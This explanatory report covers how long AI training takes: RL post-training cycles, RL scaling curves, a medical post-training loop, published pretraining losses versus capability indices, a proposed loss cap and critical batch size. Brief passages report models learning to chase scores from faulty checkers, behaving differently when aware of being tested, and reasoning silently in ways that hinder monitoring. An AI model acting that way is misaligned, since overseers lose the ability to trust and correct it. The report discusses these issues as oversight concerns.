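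The third step explains why a fixed set of tasks becomes less useful during training. When all 16 answers to a question are right, or all 16 are wrong, no answer is better than the average, so the question doesn't change the weights. As the model improves, it answers more of the questions correctly all 16 times, and the questions it never answers correctly still have no effect. Someone then has to supply new tasks that the model solves only some of the time.

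### What makes a run slow

Generating answers takes up much of the time in each round. A language model produces one token after another, so extra chips let it write more answers at once but do little to speed up a single long answer. If the software waits for the whole batch before it updates the weights, most of the chips sit idle while the last few answers finish. Labs reduce this idle time by having some chips keep generating answers with slightly outdated weights while others update the weights. The outdated weights can't be too old, because their answers would be a poor guide to what the current model would do.

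Long tasks could make reinforcement learning slower than pretraining. If each of R1-Zero's 650 rounds had required an agent to work for eight hours, and no rounds had overlapped, the run would have taken about seven months instead of eight days. Checking the results can also lengthen a round. A program can check a mathematics answer almost instantly, but the only sure way to score a new training method is to train a model with it.

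Before training starts, the lab needs environments, each made up of a task, the files and tools needed to attempt it, and a checker to score the result. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic runs thousands of them. A single faulty checker can do damage because heavy training amplifies any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the designers didn't want. Building and inspecting environments therefore adds to the cycle time.

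The run itself could be short, according to DeepSeek's own figures. Pretraining V3 took a little under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. Reinforcement learning took 198 hours for R1-Zero and about 80 more for the more polished R1, using only 512 H800s. Together, the two reinforcement learning runs used about 5% as many chip-hours as pretraining. These figures are from early 2025, and labs have since relied more heavily on reinforcement learning.

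### A curve with a ceiling

A team can stop a reinforcement learning run whenever it likes, as the 21-day extension of Olmo 3 showed, so the useful question is how much another week would add. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 chip-hours on finding out. They fitted the share of problems solved, R, to an S-shaped curve in the computation spent, C:

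R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the score before training, and A is the ceiling the score approaches. C_mid is the amount of computation that produces half the total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs.

For example, a model might start at 40%, with a ceiling of 60%, a C_mid of 10,000 chip-hours and B equal to 1. It would reach 50% after 10,000 chip-hours, 53% after 20,000, 56% after 40,000 and 58% after 80,000. With B equal to 2, it would reach 56% after 20,000 chip-hours instead of 40,000, but the ceiling would still be 60%.

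Khatri and colleagues found that many choices in the training recipe, such as how to normalise the scores or what order to present the problems in, mainly changed how fast the model improved. Using more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer was one of the few changes that affected the ceiling, raising A from 0.52 to 0.61. A larger base model had a much higher ceiling and passed the smaller one's final score using about a sixth of the reinforcement learning computation.

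The curve predicts well over a modest range, up to two or three times the chip-hours used to fit it. For a model with 8 billion weights, a fit to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run closely matched the result at 100,000. For the larger model, a fit to the first 16,000 held up to 45,000. A run of 100,000 chip-hours is also short, about four days on 1,000 chips.

The test problems came from the same pool as the training problems, so A is the ceiling for one base model, recipe and kind of task, not a limit on what the base model could ever learn. When the curve flattens, a lab can change the recipe or write new tasks and start another run within days.

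### Repeated post-training: Cura 1T

Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) describe such a loop in *Cura 1T*. To build a healthcare model, their company, Actava AI, started with Kimi-K2.6, an open trillion-weight model that Moonshot AI had released in April 2026. As in the Sage-Evolve loop, an AI agent finds a weakness in the current model and writes training examples aimed at it. The agent also mixes in examples of tasks the model already does well, so that training doesn't erase those abilities.

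The agent then trains a candidate in three stages. Supervised fine-tuning comes first because it takes little compute and shows whether the new data improves the scores. Reinforcement learning comes second. In the last stage, the model learns to answer as it would if it had extra information, such as a corrected explanation, without being given that information. A person approves the plan before training and decides afterwards whether to keep the candidate.

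Chen and colleagues ran a separate series of rounds for each skill until the gains stopped. The results for three of the skills show that the process was uneven.

| Benchmark | Start | Successive rounds | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench (using electronic health records) | 0.847 | 0.943, 0.967, 0.973 | 0.940 |
| HealthBench Professional (answering clinicians) | 0.503 | 0.601 (reverted), 0.634 | 0.662 |
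| MedXpertQA (expert medical questions) | 0.569 | 0.541 (reverted), 0.545 (reverted), 0.603, 0.636, 0.440 (reverted) | 0.655 |

Four of these ten rounds failed. The first HealthBench round raised the average but made a subset of the answers much worse, so the reviewers rejected it. In two of the MedXpertQA rounds, the agent corrected the model's reasoning when the problem was a lack of medical knowledge, and the scores fell. The fourth failure came from training the model on overlong reasoning, after which it began to produce answers that never ended. Every MedAgentBench round raised the score, by 0.096, 0.024 and then 0.006, and the last gain came from fixing a mistake in the test set-up.

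The released model came from one final training run on the combined data from all the series. It scored 0.033 below the best specialised version on MedAgentBench because it had to hold several skills in one set of weights.

On HealthBench, the best of several attempts by the starting model scored little better than its average attempt. Training the model on its own best answers therefore offered almost no benefit, and new examples had to come from elsewhere. For some gaps, the agent obtained corrected explanations from a stronger outside model. Chen and colleagues call the process recursive self-improvement, but they report gains in medicine and in retaining general skills, and don't show that a better Cura was better at running the loop.

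### Equal loss, unequal capability

A specialised model can't show, after only a few rounds, how far post-training can improve general ability. Better evidence appeared in late 2026, when two labs published pretraining losses that they had previously kept secret. OpenAI's chief scientist released the losses of the company's models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Anthropic's chief science officer replied twelve days later with the losses of Anthropic's models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026).

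A lab measures pretraining loss by running the base model on text that wasn't in its training data and recording the probability the model assigned to each actual next token. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. With natural logarithms, a loss of 0.90 means that the model typically assigned the right token a probability of about 41%. Perplexity is the same measure on a different scale. Reinforcement learning happens after pretraining and doesn't affect this loss, so if two finished models had the same pretraining loss, most of the difference between them probably comes from what the lab did afterward.

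The table lists those losses, as 凤凰网 reports them, alongside two capability indices that each combine many benchmarks. One is Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, and the other is the public index from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. "Claude 3.6 Sonnet" is the common name for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

| Model | Pretraining loss (each lab's own scale) | Anthropic's index | Epoch AI's index |
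|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.8 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.7 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 147.1 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 | 130.0 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 | 134.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 | 141.8 |

GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores 22 points higher on one index and 18 on the other. Epoch AI sets its scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model of June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship of August 2025, scores 150. The gain from GPT-4o to o3 is about as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The three Claude models gained 10 to 12 points without any visible change in loss. GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was clearly less capable, and Epoch AI's error ranges for the two don't overlap.

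OpenAI's losses can't be compared with Anthropic's. OpenAI measures its loss on text from its own codebase (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*), while Anthropic uses different data. The labs also split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 900. If one lab splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,500, the first reports a loss of 0.90 and the second 0.60. Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which makes its losses look lower (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Measuring every model on one shared text and dividing the total loss by the text's length in characters would remove most of the problem.

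Even within one lab, two models with equal loss may have different base models. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that OpenAI's losses barely moved between GPT-4 in 2023 and GPT-5.2 in late 2025, so nearly all of its progress in those years came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. But OpenAI kept pretraining new models throughout that period, including GPT-4o. A new base model that matches the old one's loss but needs less compute to run is still an advance, because the same chips can produce more attempts per day in reinforcement learning.

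DeepSeek is a cleaner case because it said that four successive releases all used the V3 base model. On Epoch AI's index, the original V3 scored 133.1 in December 2024 and R1 scored 139.7 in January 2025. A version of V3 with better post-training scored 137.1 in March, and a second R1 scored 142.0 in May. Scores therefore rose by nearly 9 points in five months with the same pretrained weights. Three-quarters of that gain came with the first R1, and the error ranges of the two R1 versions overlap.

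Part of these gains comes from longer answers. Reasoning models write long chains of thought before they reply, so each answer takes more computation. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) notes that longer reasoning and heavier reinforcement learning arrived in the same few months, which makes their effects hard to separate. The study found that reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models, on three of the four measures it examined.

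Those three measures lean towards programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. The fourth gives a model five attempts at an unusual machine learning problem, without outside tools. It showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. AI research falls somewhere in between, because much of the engineering is easy to check, while the value of a research direction may take months to become clear.

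### If pretraining stopped

In his post, Pachocki proposes that labs agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour has reached a specified milestone. Such an agreement could lead every lab to stop pretraining while keeping all its other loops running.

Pachocki thinks a model's intelligence comes from training it to predict text, and that most other techniques are ways of harnessing that intelligence. On this view, loss is the natural quantity to limit because it sums up broad ability in one number, doesn't top out as benchmarks do, and gives a warning before reinforcement learning begins. He expects further transformative capabilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's best released model, has a loss of 0.761, and an internal model from November 2026 has a loss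 of 0.732. At the pace Cotra and Denain measured for 2026, about 0.16 a year, the internal model's loss is only two and a half to four months of progress from that range.

According to 凤凰网, Kaplan shares the aim of slowing down but gives three reasons against using loss as the limit. The first, based on the table, is that a cap between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model. In *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, Faisal (2026) quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give a lower bound on capability but no upper bound.

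Kaplan's second reason is that a lab could make its loss look worse with almost no downside, for example by changing how it lowers the learning rate at the end of pretraining or by training partly on another objective. Customers don't pay for a low loss, so the lab has no incentive to avoid this. But a lab that wants a worse capability score has to ship a worse product or lie.

His third objection, about safety, is that a cap on pretraining would push labs towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, where faulty environments can teach a model to chase scores. In an automated audit of four Claude models that went through post-training together, the larger ones misbehaved less, with misbehaviour scores falling from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. Kaplan calls this preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested. He also concedes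 that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor, though he expects the models used as monitors to improve too. He would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is more favourable to the cap but doubts it would hold for long. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think existing base models may already be good enough for post-training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then probably build still smarter systems without breaching the cap. They also warn that labs would keep discovering better pretraining methods without using them. If the cap were lifted, or a lab broke it,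 these unused methods would bring a rapid jump in capabilities. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that Anthropic raised the same problem.

Larsen and colleagues still judge that the cap would do more good than harm, because it would provide more time and labs could add further limits later. They also take seriously the risk of gaming the cap. A model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but still have infinite perplexity, so outside auditors would need to read the training code and perhaps retrain a model briefly to reveal what it can do.

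The main disagreement is over how much more reinforcement learning can get out of a fixed base model. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, support Pachocki's view. They compared small and medium-sized open models before and after reinforcement learning. The trained versions did better on the first attempt, but with enough attempts the base models solved more of the problems. Training had mostly made the models more reliable at things they could already do. That can still matter a great deal, because an agent that works for hours needs every step to go right. If each of 100 steps succeeds 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time.

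The capability indices allow a rough estimate of the pace after the first jump. From o1 to o3, in the four months to April 2025, OpenAI gained 4.4 points on Epoch AI's index with almost no change in loss. DeepSeek gained 2.3 points between its two R1 versions in about the same time. OpenAI's rate was roughly 13 points a year and DeepSeek's roughly 6. The best reasoning models overall gained 14 points a year, partly because of new base models. Post-training alone may therefore sustain between half and nearly all of the recent pace for several months. Neither case lasted long enough to show when the gains would level off, and models in 2026 have already been through far more reinforcement learning than V3 had when DeepSeek began.

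The boundary of the experiment is also blurred because, as Kaplan notes, labs under a cap could keep improving the base model by moving ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage.

Anthropic is now running a short and partial version of this test. StanislavKrym (2026) quotes its chief executive, Dario Amodei, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* as saying that the company has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. If each round of post-training takes nine days, as Olmo 3's did, six weeks is long enough for four rounds. The test won't be clean, because Anthropic is also moving researchers from capabilities to safety work, which may slow its other loops.

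## Why a pretraining run takes months

Six weeks is slightly less than the 44 days of Olmo 3's main pretraining run, and Olmo 3 is much smaller than the leading companies' models. The length of a run depends on three numbers:

duration = C / (N × u)

C is the number of operations (single additions or multiplications) in the whole run, N is the number of chips, and u is the number of useful operations each chip performs per second.

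If 100,000 chips each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ a second and finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. With 30,000 chips, the same run takes about 96 days.

During training, chips run well below their advertised speed because they have to wait for one another's results. The illustration uses about 40% of an Nvidia H100's theoretical speed. Breakdowns also slow training. *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) notes that Meta's engineers could not train their OPT model on 128 servers for more than a day or two at a time, because failures kept requiring manual intervention.

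A lab can largely choose the other two numbers. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight per token, so 10²⁶ operations would train a model with one trillion weights on about 17 trillion tokens. The lab could shorten the run by using a smaller model, less text or more chips, although beyond a certain point extra chips help very little. Arithmetic alone therefore doesn't explain why runs last months.

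### The longest run worth starting

Sevilla and colleagues considered a lab that has a fixed budget and wants the best possible model by a fixed deadline, T. Starting early gives the lab's chips longer to run, but waiting lets it buy better chips and use better training methods. The lab therefore maximises effective computation, the number of operations multiplied by the efficiency of the methods.

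If chips and methods together improve at a continuous yearly rate g, a run that starts at time S and ends at T yields effective computation of

F = H₀e^(gS) × (T − S)

where H₀ is the yield per year at time zero. The derivative with respect to the starting time is

dF/dS = H₀e^(gS) × [g(T − S) − 1]

which is zero when T − S = 1/g. A lab planning a longer run than that would do better to start later, since the improvement in chips and methods would outweigh the lost time.

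Epoch AI's updated calculation uses improvements of 3x a year in algorithms and 1.35x a year in computation per dollar. Taking natural logarithms converts these to continuous rates, which can be added: 1.10 + 0.30 = 1.40. The best run length is therefore 1/1.40 of a year, or 8.6 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. In 2022, Sevilla and colleagues had to use a rate from image recognition, where efficiency had risen 44-fold in seven years, and they calculated a limit of 1.2 years. Counting only hardware improvements, the limit would have been 3.6 years. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three newer estimates for language models, all equivalent to about 3x to 4x a year. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) estimated a higher rate from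 capability scores, though they consider it broadly consistent with earlier work.

If AI speeds up the research itself, the best run gets shorter.

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Combined rate g | Best run length |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 1.40 | 8.6 months |
| 6x (the top of Epoch AI's range) | 2.09 | 5.7 months |
| 10x | 2.60 | 4.6 months |
| 100x | 4.91 | 2.4 months |

In this model, faster research shortens the training run to less than 8.6 months. The run shrinks by a slightly smaller factor than research speeds up, because hardware in the table keeps improving at its old pace. When algorithmic progress rises from 3x to 100x a year, its continuous growth rate becomes 4.2 times as high, while the run becomes 3.5 times shorter. In every row, the available chips and methods together improve by a factor of e, or about 2.7, during the run.

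A lab also loses little by stopping early. A run of length L yields gL × e^(1 − gL) times the effective computation of the best run. In the first row of the table, where the best run takes 8.6 months, a run of half that length still yields 82% as much, and a three-month run yields 67%. A lab can do nearly three three-month runs in 8.6 months, and use what it learns from each one in the next.

The limit on run length depends on the model's assumptions. Growing budgets give labs another reason to wait, and including them cuts the limit from 1.2 years to 6.5 months on the 2022 figures. But a lab that can add newly bought chips during a run doesn't need to wait for the money, so Epoch AI leaves budgets out. In May 2026, Sevilla and colleagues added a case in which the lab can add chips midway but can't change its methods, and the limit was 10.2 months. Being able to change some methods midway,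 as the K2 Team did with its data mixture, weakens the case for short runs. But uncertainty about next year's methods strengthens that case, because it gives a lab good reason not to tie up its chips for a year.

### How long runs have lasted

Epoch AI found training times for 38 of the language models released since 2020 that ranked among the five largest by computation at release. These times grew by about 1.4x a year. If that continued, runs would reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027, with a 90% interval of August 2025 to September 2029. Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, so once they stop lengthening, labs will have to add chips faster or accept slower growth in computation.

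Past runs have largely fit the limit, but the reasoning behind it has held up less well. In 2023, a student working with Epoch AI researchers checked the model behind the limit against 95 past runs, of language models and other systems. The longest lasted six months, which exceeded only the strictest version of the limit, 5.4 months at the time. But the average run used a type of chip that was already two and a half years old, so the developers can hardly have been timing their runs to use the newest hardware. New chips arrive every year or two, and most runs are too short for a modest delay to make a better one available. People from EleutherAI, an open research group, said that hardware and software were too hard to predict for anyone to plan runs this way.

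The model also assumes that a lab's chips are worthless once the run ends. In reality, labs keep using their chips after a run, or rent them. If a lab could rent any number of chips for any length of time, its best plan would be to wait until just before the deadline and train very briefly on an enormous number of them. The number of chips one run can be spread across would then determine its length.

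A researcher at Epoch AI replied that developers mostly weigh the improvement they see during training against the attention and market share they lose by releasing late. The researcher still defended a limit of roughly a year for as long as chips and algorithms improve at recent rates. This seems right. Like the formula, the commercial motive favors shorter runs when progress is faster, because developers lose more by releasing late when rivals are improving quickly. But this reasoning doesn't support a figure as exact as 8.6 months or a precise forecast of how much shorter runs will become.

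### Frontier models below 10²⁶ operations

Newer evidence suggests that a leading model needs less computation than outsiders had assumed. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the frontier. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, McCandlish credited much of the recent progress to better algorithms. He expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the algorithm research, even if training runs don't grow much.

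backslashN (2026) points out in *backslashN's Shortform* that the total includes post-training, so the pretraining runs were smaller still. But "most" leaves room for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov replies that the statement is consistent with the largest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. McCandlish also believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its rivals' runs may be larger.

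Anthropic didn't publish how long these runs took or how many chips they used. At the speed in the illustration, 10²⁶ operations take about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $140 million at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts the company's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026. A run of this size would cost about 1.4% of that, though the total also has to cover serving customers and every kind of research.

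The disclosure therefore complicates the trend towards longer runs. If each run stayed at 10²⁶ operations while the lab put four times as many chips on it every year, a 90-day run would take 23 days a year later and about 6 days the year after, as long as training sped up in proportion to the number of chips. Nobody outside Anthropic knows whether it uses its new chips this way. 凤凰网 reports Kaplan's view that experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning still need large amounts of computation. Kaplan also thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run exceeding 10²⁶ operations, even if it put no limit on the speed of its research.

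### Seven times faster since early 2026

OpenAI's published losses measure how much its pretraining has improved, but not how long each run took. Cotra and Denain, of the AI testing organisation METR, fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of the released models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. METR puts the speedup at four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report. Loss fell from 0.904 for GPT-4o to 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra, which means that the typical probability the model gives to the right token rose from about 40% to 47%.

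The researcher Toby Ord raised the possibility that part of the bend in the curve comes from the measurement. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but notes that OpenAI itself admits the test set is small. Larger runs could also account for some of the bend. OpenAI's chart shows only dates on the horizontal axis. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same chart with training computation there instead, which would help to separate the effect of bigger runs from that of better methods.

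A backlog of unused research would produce a similar bend. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, criticises Cotra and Denain for leaving out this explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied everything it had learned, and then trained on chips it already had. Such a catch-up would be largely a one-off, and the loss should fall more slowly once the backlog is gone.

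AI may also have made research faster. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR assessment of Anthropic from November. METR found that capabilities had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times), and attributed most of the increase to AI doing research. If algorithmic efficiency also improved twice as fast, its annual gain would rise from 3x to 9x, and the best run length would fall from 8.6 months to 4.8.

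Anthropic's losses, which 凤凰网 lists, show a much smaller acceleration. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.250 for Mythos Preview in April 2026, or about 0.020 a year. They then fell roughly twice as fast, by about 0.043 a year, to 0.225 for an unreleased model in November 2026. Techkoll reports that METR also finds Anthropic's speedup less clear than OpenAI's, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026 while OpenAI's was nearly flat. This suggests that the backlog explains much of OpenAI's sevenfold figure.

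Neither the Epoch Capabilities Index nor METR's own capability index changes trend when OpenAI's loss does. In a research note from 5 December, three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use long outputs, and that OpenAI's models have relied on this skill and on the base model to different degrees over time. If so, reasoning could have driven progress while the loss was flat, with pretraining contributing more in 2026. This is a hypothesis, but it fits the large gains from GPT-4o to o3 at almost constant loss.

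### Shorter runs or larger gains

Loss could fall faster because each run takes less time, because new runs finish more often, or because each run gains more. If shorter runs accounted for the whole sevenfold increase, a three-month run would now take less than two weeks, and nothing public suggests that it does. gw says outsiders estimate that the largest runs take three to four months, and infers that five or six months separated Spud from GPT-6.2 Astra. More likely, OpenAI finishes useful runs more often and gains more from each. For example, if it went from one successful new base model a year to three, each would have to lower the loss 2.4 times as much as before to reach the sevenfold rate.

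It is harder to tell how long Anthropic's unreleased models took to pretrain. It had one in August 2026 with a pretraining loss of 0.238 and a score of 175.8 on its capability index, another in September with 0.231 and 181.8, and the one in November with 0.225 and 186.3. Because reinforcement learning doesn't change the pretraining loss, the three probably differ in their pretraining. They are only one to two months apart, so either the runs were short, several were under way at once, or the later models continued from the weights of the earlier ones. Anthropic has not published the start and end dates of each run, which would show which explanation is right.

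## Critical batch size: how far more chips can shorten a run

Adding chips shortens a training run only up to a point. Training is a long series of steps, and each step has to wait for the one before it, so extra chips can share only the work inside a step. If 30,000 chips finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 96 days, 2.9 million chips might not finish it in a day, even though simple division suggests they would.

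### Why steps have to wait

At each step, the training software runs the model on a batch of text and calculates the gradient, which measures how a small change to each weight would affect the loss. It then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss. The next step uses the gradient at the new weights, so it can't start until the current step finishes.

The work inside a step is easier to divide. Several groups of chips can each hold a copy of the model and process a share of the batch, and the groups then average their gradients. With twice as many chips, a lab can process a batch twice as large in about the same time. That shortens the run only if the larger batch lets the model reach the same loss in fewer steps.

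Doubling a small batch nearly halves the number of training steps. The gradient from one batch is an estimate of the gradient over all the training text, and its random error shrinks with the square root of the batch size, as in an opinion poll. When the batch is small, the estimate is mostly noise, so the software has to take small steps and let the errors cancel out over many of them. Once two random batches give almost the same gradient, a larger batch barely improves the estimate, so it saves few steps.

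McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, put this into a formula. If the software always chooses the best step size for a batch of size B, one step lowers the loss by

ΔL = ΔL_max / (1 + B_noise / B)

ΔL_max is the improvement from a perfectly accurate gradient. B_noise is the gradient noise scale, the batch size at which the noise and the signal are about equally strong. In its simplest form, it is the variance of the gradient across examples, summed over all the weights, divided by the squared length of the average gradient. A batch one-ninth the size of the noise scale achieves 10% of the possible improvement, a batch equal to it achieves 50%, and a batch nine times the noise scale achieves 90%. The noise scale usually grows during training because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves, while the gradients of individual examples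 still vary about as much as before.

### Trading computation for time

Adding up the steps of a whole run gives a relation between S, the number of steps, and E, the number of examples (for a language model, tokens) needed to reach a given loss:

(S/S_min − 1)(E/E_min − 1) = 1

S_min is the smallest possible number of steps, which would require enormous batches. E_min is the smallest possible number of examples, which would require tiny ones. McCandlish and colleagues define the critical batch size as B_crit = E_min / S_min. Because E = B × S, the relation can also be written as two equations:

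S = S_min (1 + B_crit / B)

E = E_min (1 + B / B_crit)

If every step takes the same time, S sets the length of the run and E sets the amount of computation.

| Batch size, as a multiple of critical | Steps, as a multiple of the minimum | Examples, as a multiple of the minimum | Run length compared with critical | Computation compared with critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 6 | 1.2 | 3 times as long | 0.6 times |
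| 1 | 2 | 2 | same | same |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 | 25% shorter | 1.5 times |
| 4 | 1.25 | 5 | 37.5% shorter | 2.5 times |
| 10 | 1.1 | 11 | 45% shorter | 5.5 times |

A lab whose batch is a fifth of the critical size can cut its run to a third of its length with five times the chips, using 67% more computation. A lab already at the critical size can at most halve its run, however many chips it adds. The time saved by adding chips therefore depends heavily on a lab's current batch size, which the leading companies don't publish.

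The derivation assumes a simple training method, an ideal step size and a smooth, bowl-shaped loss. McCandlish and colleagues still found that the relation fitted most of their runs well, on tasks from image recognition to video games. The critical batch size ranged from about 20 images for a small image compressor to over 10 million observations for the game Dota 2.

*Power Lines* (Bergsma, Dey and colleagues, 2025) found that the relation also fits language models fairly well, except at very small batch sizes. It fits less well with a now common training schedule that holds the step size constant for most of the run and lowers it at the end. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derived a replacement relation for that schedule. Under it, batches below a certain size never reach the target loss, and a moderate batch size uses the fewest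 tokens. Going well beyond that moderate size still takes extra tokens.

### Measuring it

Repeating a frontier run at ten batch sizes would take too much compute, so researchers measure the critical batch size on small models or estimate it indirectly. The noise scale is the estimate that takes the least compute, and OpenAI used it when training GPT-3. But in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) found it unreliable. For two Olmo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion weights, it was several orders of magnitude below the critical batch size they measured directly.

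To measure the critical batch size directly, they took checkpoints from different points in a run and trained each for another 2 billion tokens at several batch sizes. They then picked the largest batch size that kept the loss within 0.01 of the loss at smaller batch sizes. This size was near zero at the start of the run, rose quickly and levelled off at about 17 million tokens for both models.

A lab can therefore start with small batches and enlarge them as training goes on. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the 1-billion-weight model, it needed 43% fewer steps than a run that kept the small batch throughout, and finished with a slightly lower loss (2.543 against 2.549). A run that used the largest batch from the start needed 75% fewer steps and finished with a barely higher loss, 2.551. The small-batch run was the best of the three at predicting the correct answers to benchmark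 questions. *Seesaw* (2025) notes that recent large runs commonly raise the batch size as they go, so labs already get some of this saving.

Zhang, Morwani and colleagues (2024), in *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?*, instead trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion weights to a fixed loss at many batch sizes. They defined the critical batch size as the one at which a run needs 20% more steps than perfect scaling would predict, which is roughly a fifth of McCandlish's critical size. When they varied model size and data separately, the critical batch size rose with more data but barely changed with model size. For a model of 302 million weights trained on D tokens, it was about 22.91 × D^0.47 tokens. Bergsma and colleagues used a different setup and found nearly the same exponent, 0.46.

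An exponent near 0.5 means that four times the data allows batches twice as large, so the run still needs twice as many steps. Larger training sets allow the use of more chips, but they also increase the minimum run time.

K2-Horizon provides a rough check of the formula at large scale. Its pretraining run averaged 34 million tokens a step, and the formula gives a critical batch size of 36 million for its 15.1 trillion training tokens. The match could be luck, because the formula comes from runs on at most about 25 billion tokens, 600 times less data. If the formula holds at this scale, five times as many chips could have cut K2-Horizon's pretraining time to about a third. But if the critical batch size stays at 17 million tokens however long training lasts, K2-Horizon's average batch was already above it, and more chips would have saved much less time. Merrill and colleagues say it is unclear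 whether the growth in critical batch size they saw within a run agrees with the square-root rule.

How large a batch can usefully get depends on the kind of data as well as the amount. *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?* (2026) compared five datasets using a very small model. On datasets where larger batches still gave nearly the best loss, training also reached the "edge of stability" at larger batches, meaning the point at which slightly bigger steps would make training diverge. This suggests one reason the benefit of larger batches fades: their cleaner gradients help by making bigger steps worthwhile, but stability limits how big those steps can be.

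### Newer optimizers

The critical batch size also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns a gradient into a change in the weights. AdamW, the usual choice, scales each weight's change according to the recent size of that weight's gradients. Muon and SOAP treat a layer's weights as a matrix and stop a few dominant patterns in the gradient from taking up most of the step.

In *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond*, Khona, Vavre and colleagues (2026) tested these optimizers at NVIDIA on models of up to 72 billion weights. Muon and SOAP trained stably at batch sizes of up to 100 million tokens, while AdamW got worse. One comparison used a 30-billion-weight model and 3 trillion tokens, with the larger batches phased in early in training.

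| Optimizer and batch size | MMLU (general knowledge) | MMLU-Pro (a harder version) | Coding average | Mathematics average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW, 25 million tokens | 73.4 | 54.5 | 62.2 | 79.7 |
| Muon, 25 million | 73.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 | 82.5 |
| Muon, 50 million | 74.8 | 56.8 | 63.7 | 81.6 |
| Muon, 75 million | 74.0 | 55.6 | 61.9 | 81.5 |

Muon roughly matched AdamW with just over a third as many steps. But its MMLU-Pro score fell as the batch grew, so some of the time was saved by giving up part of the improvement Muon had brought.

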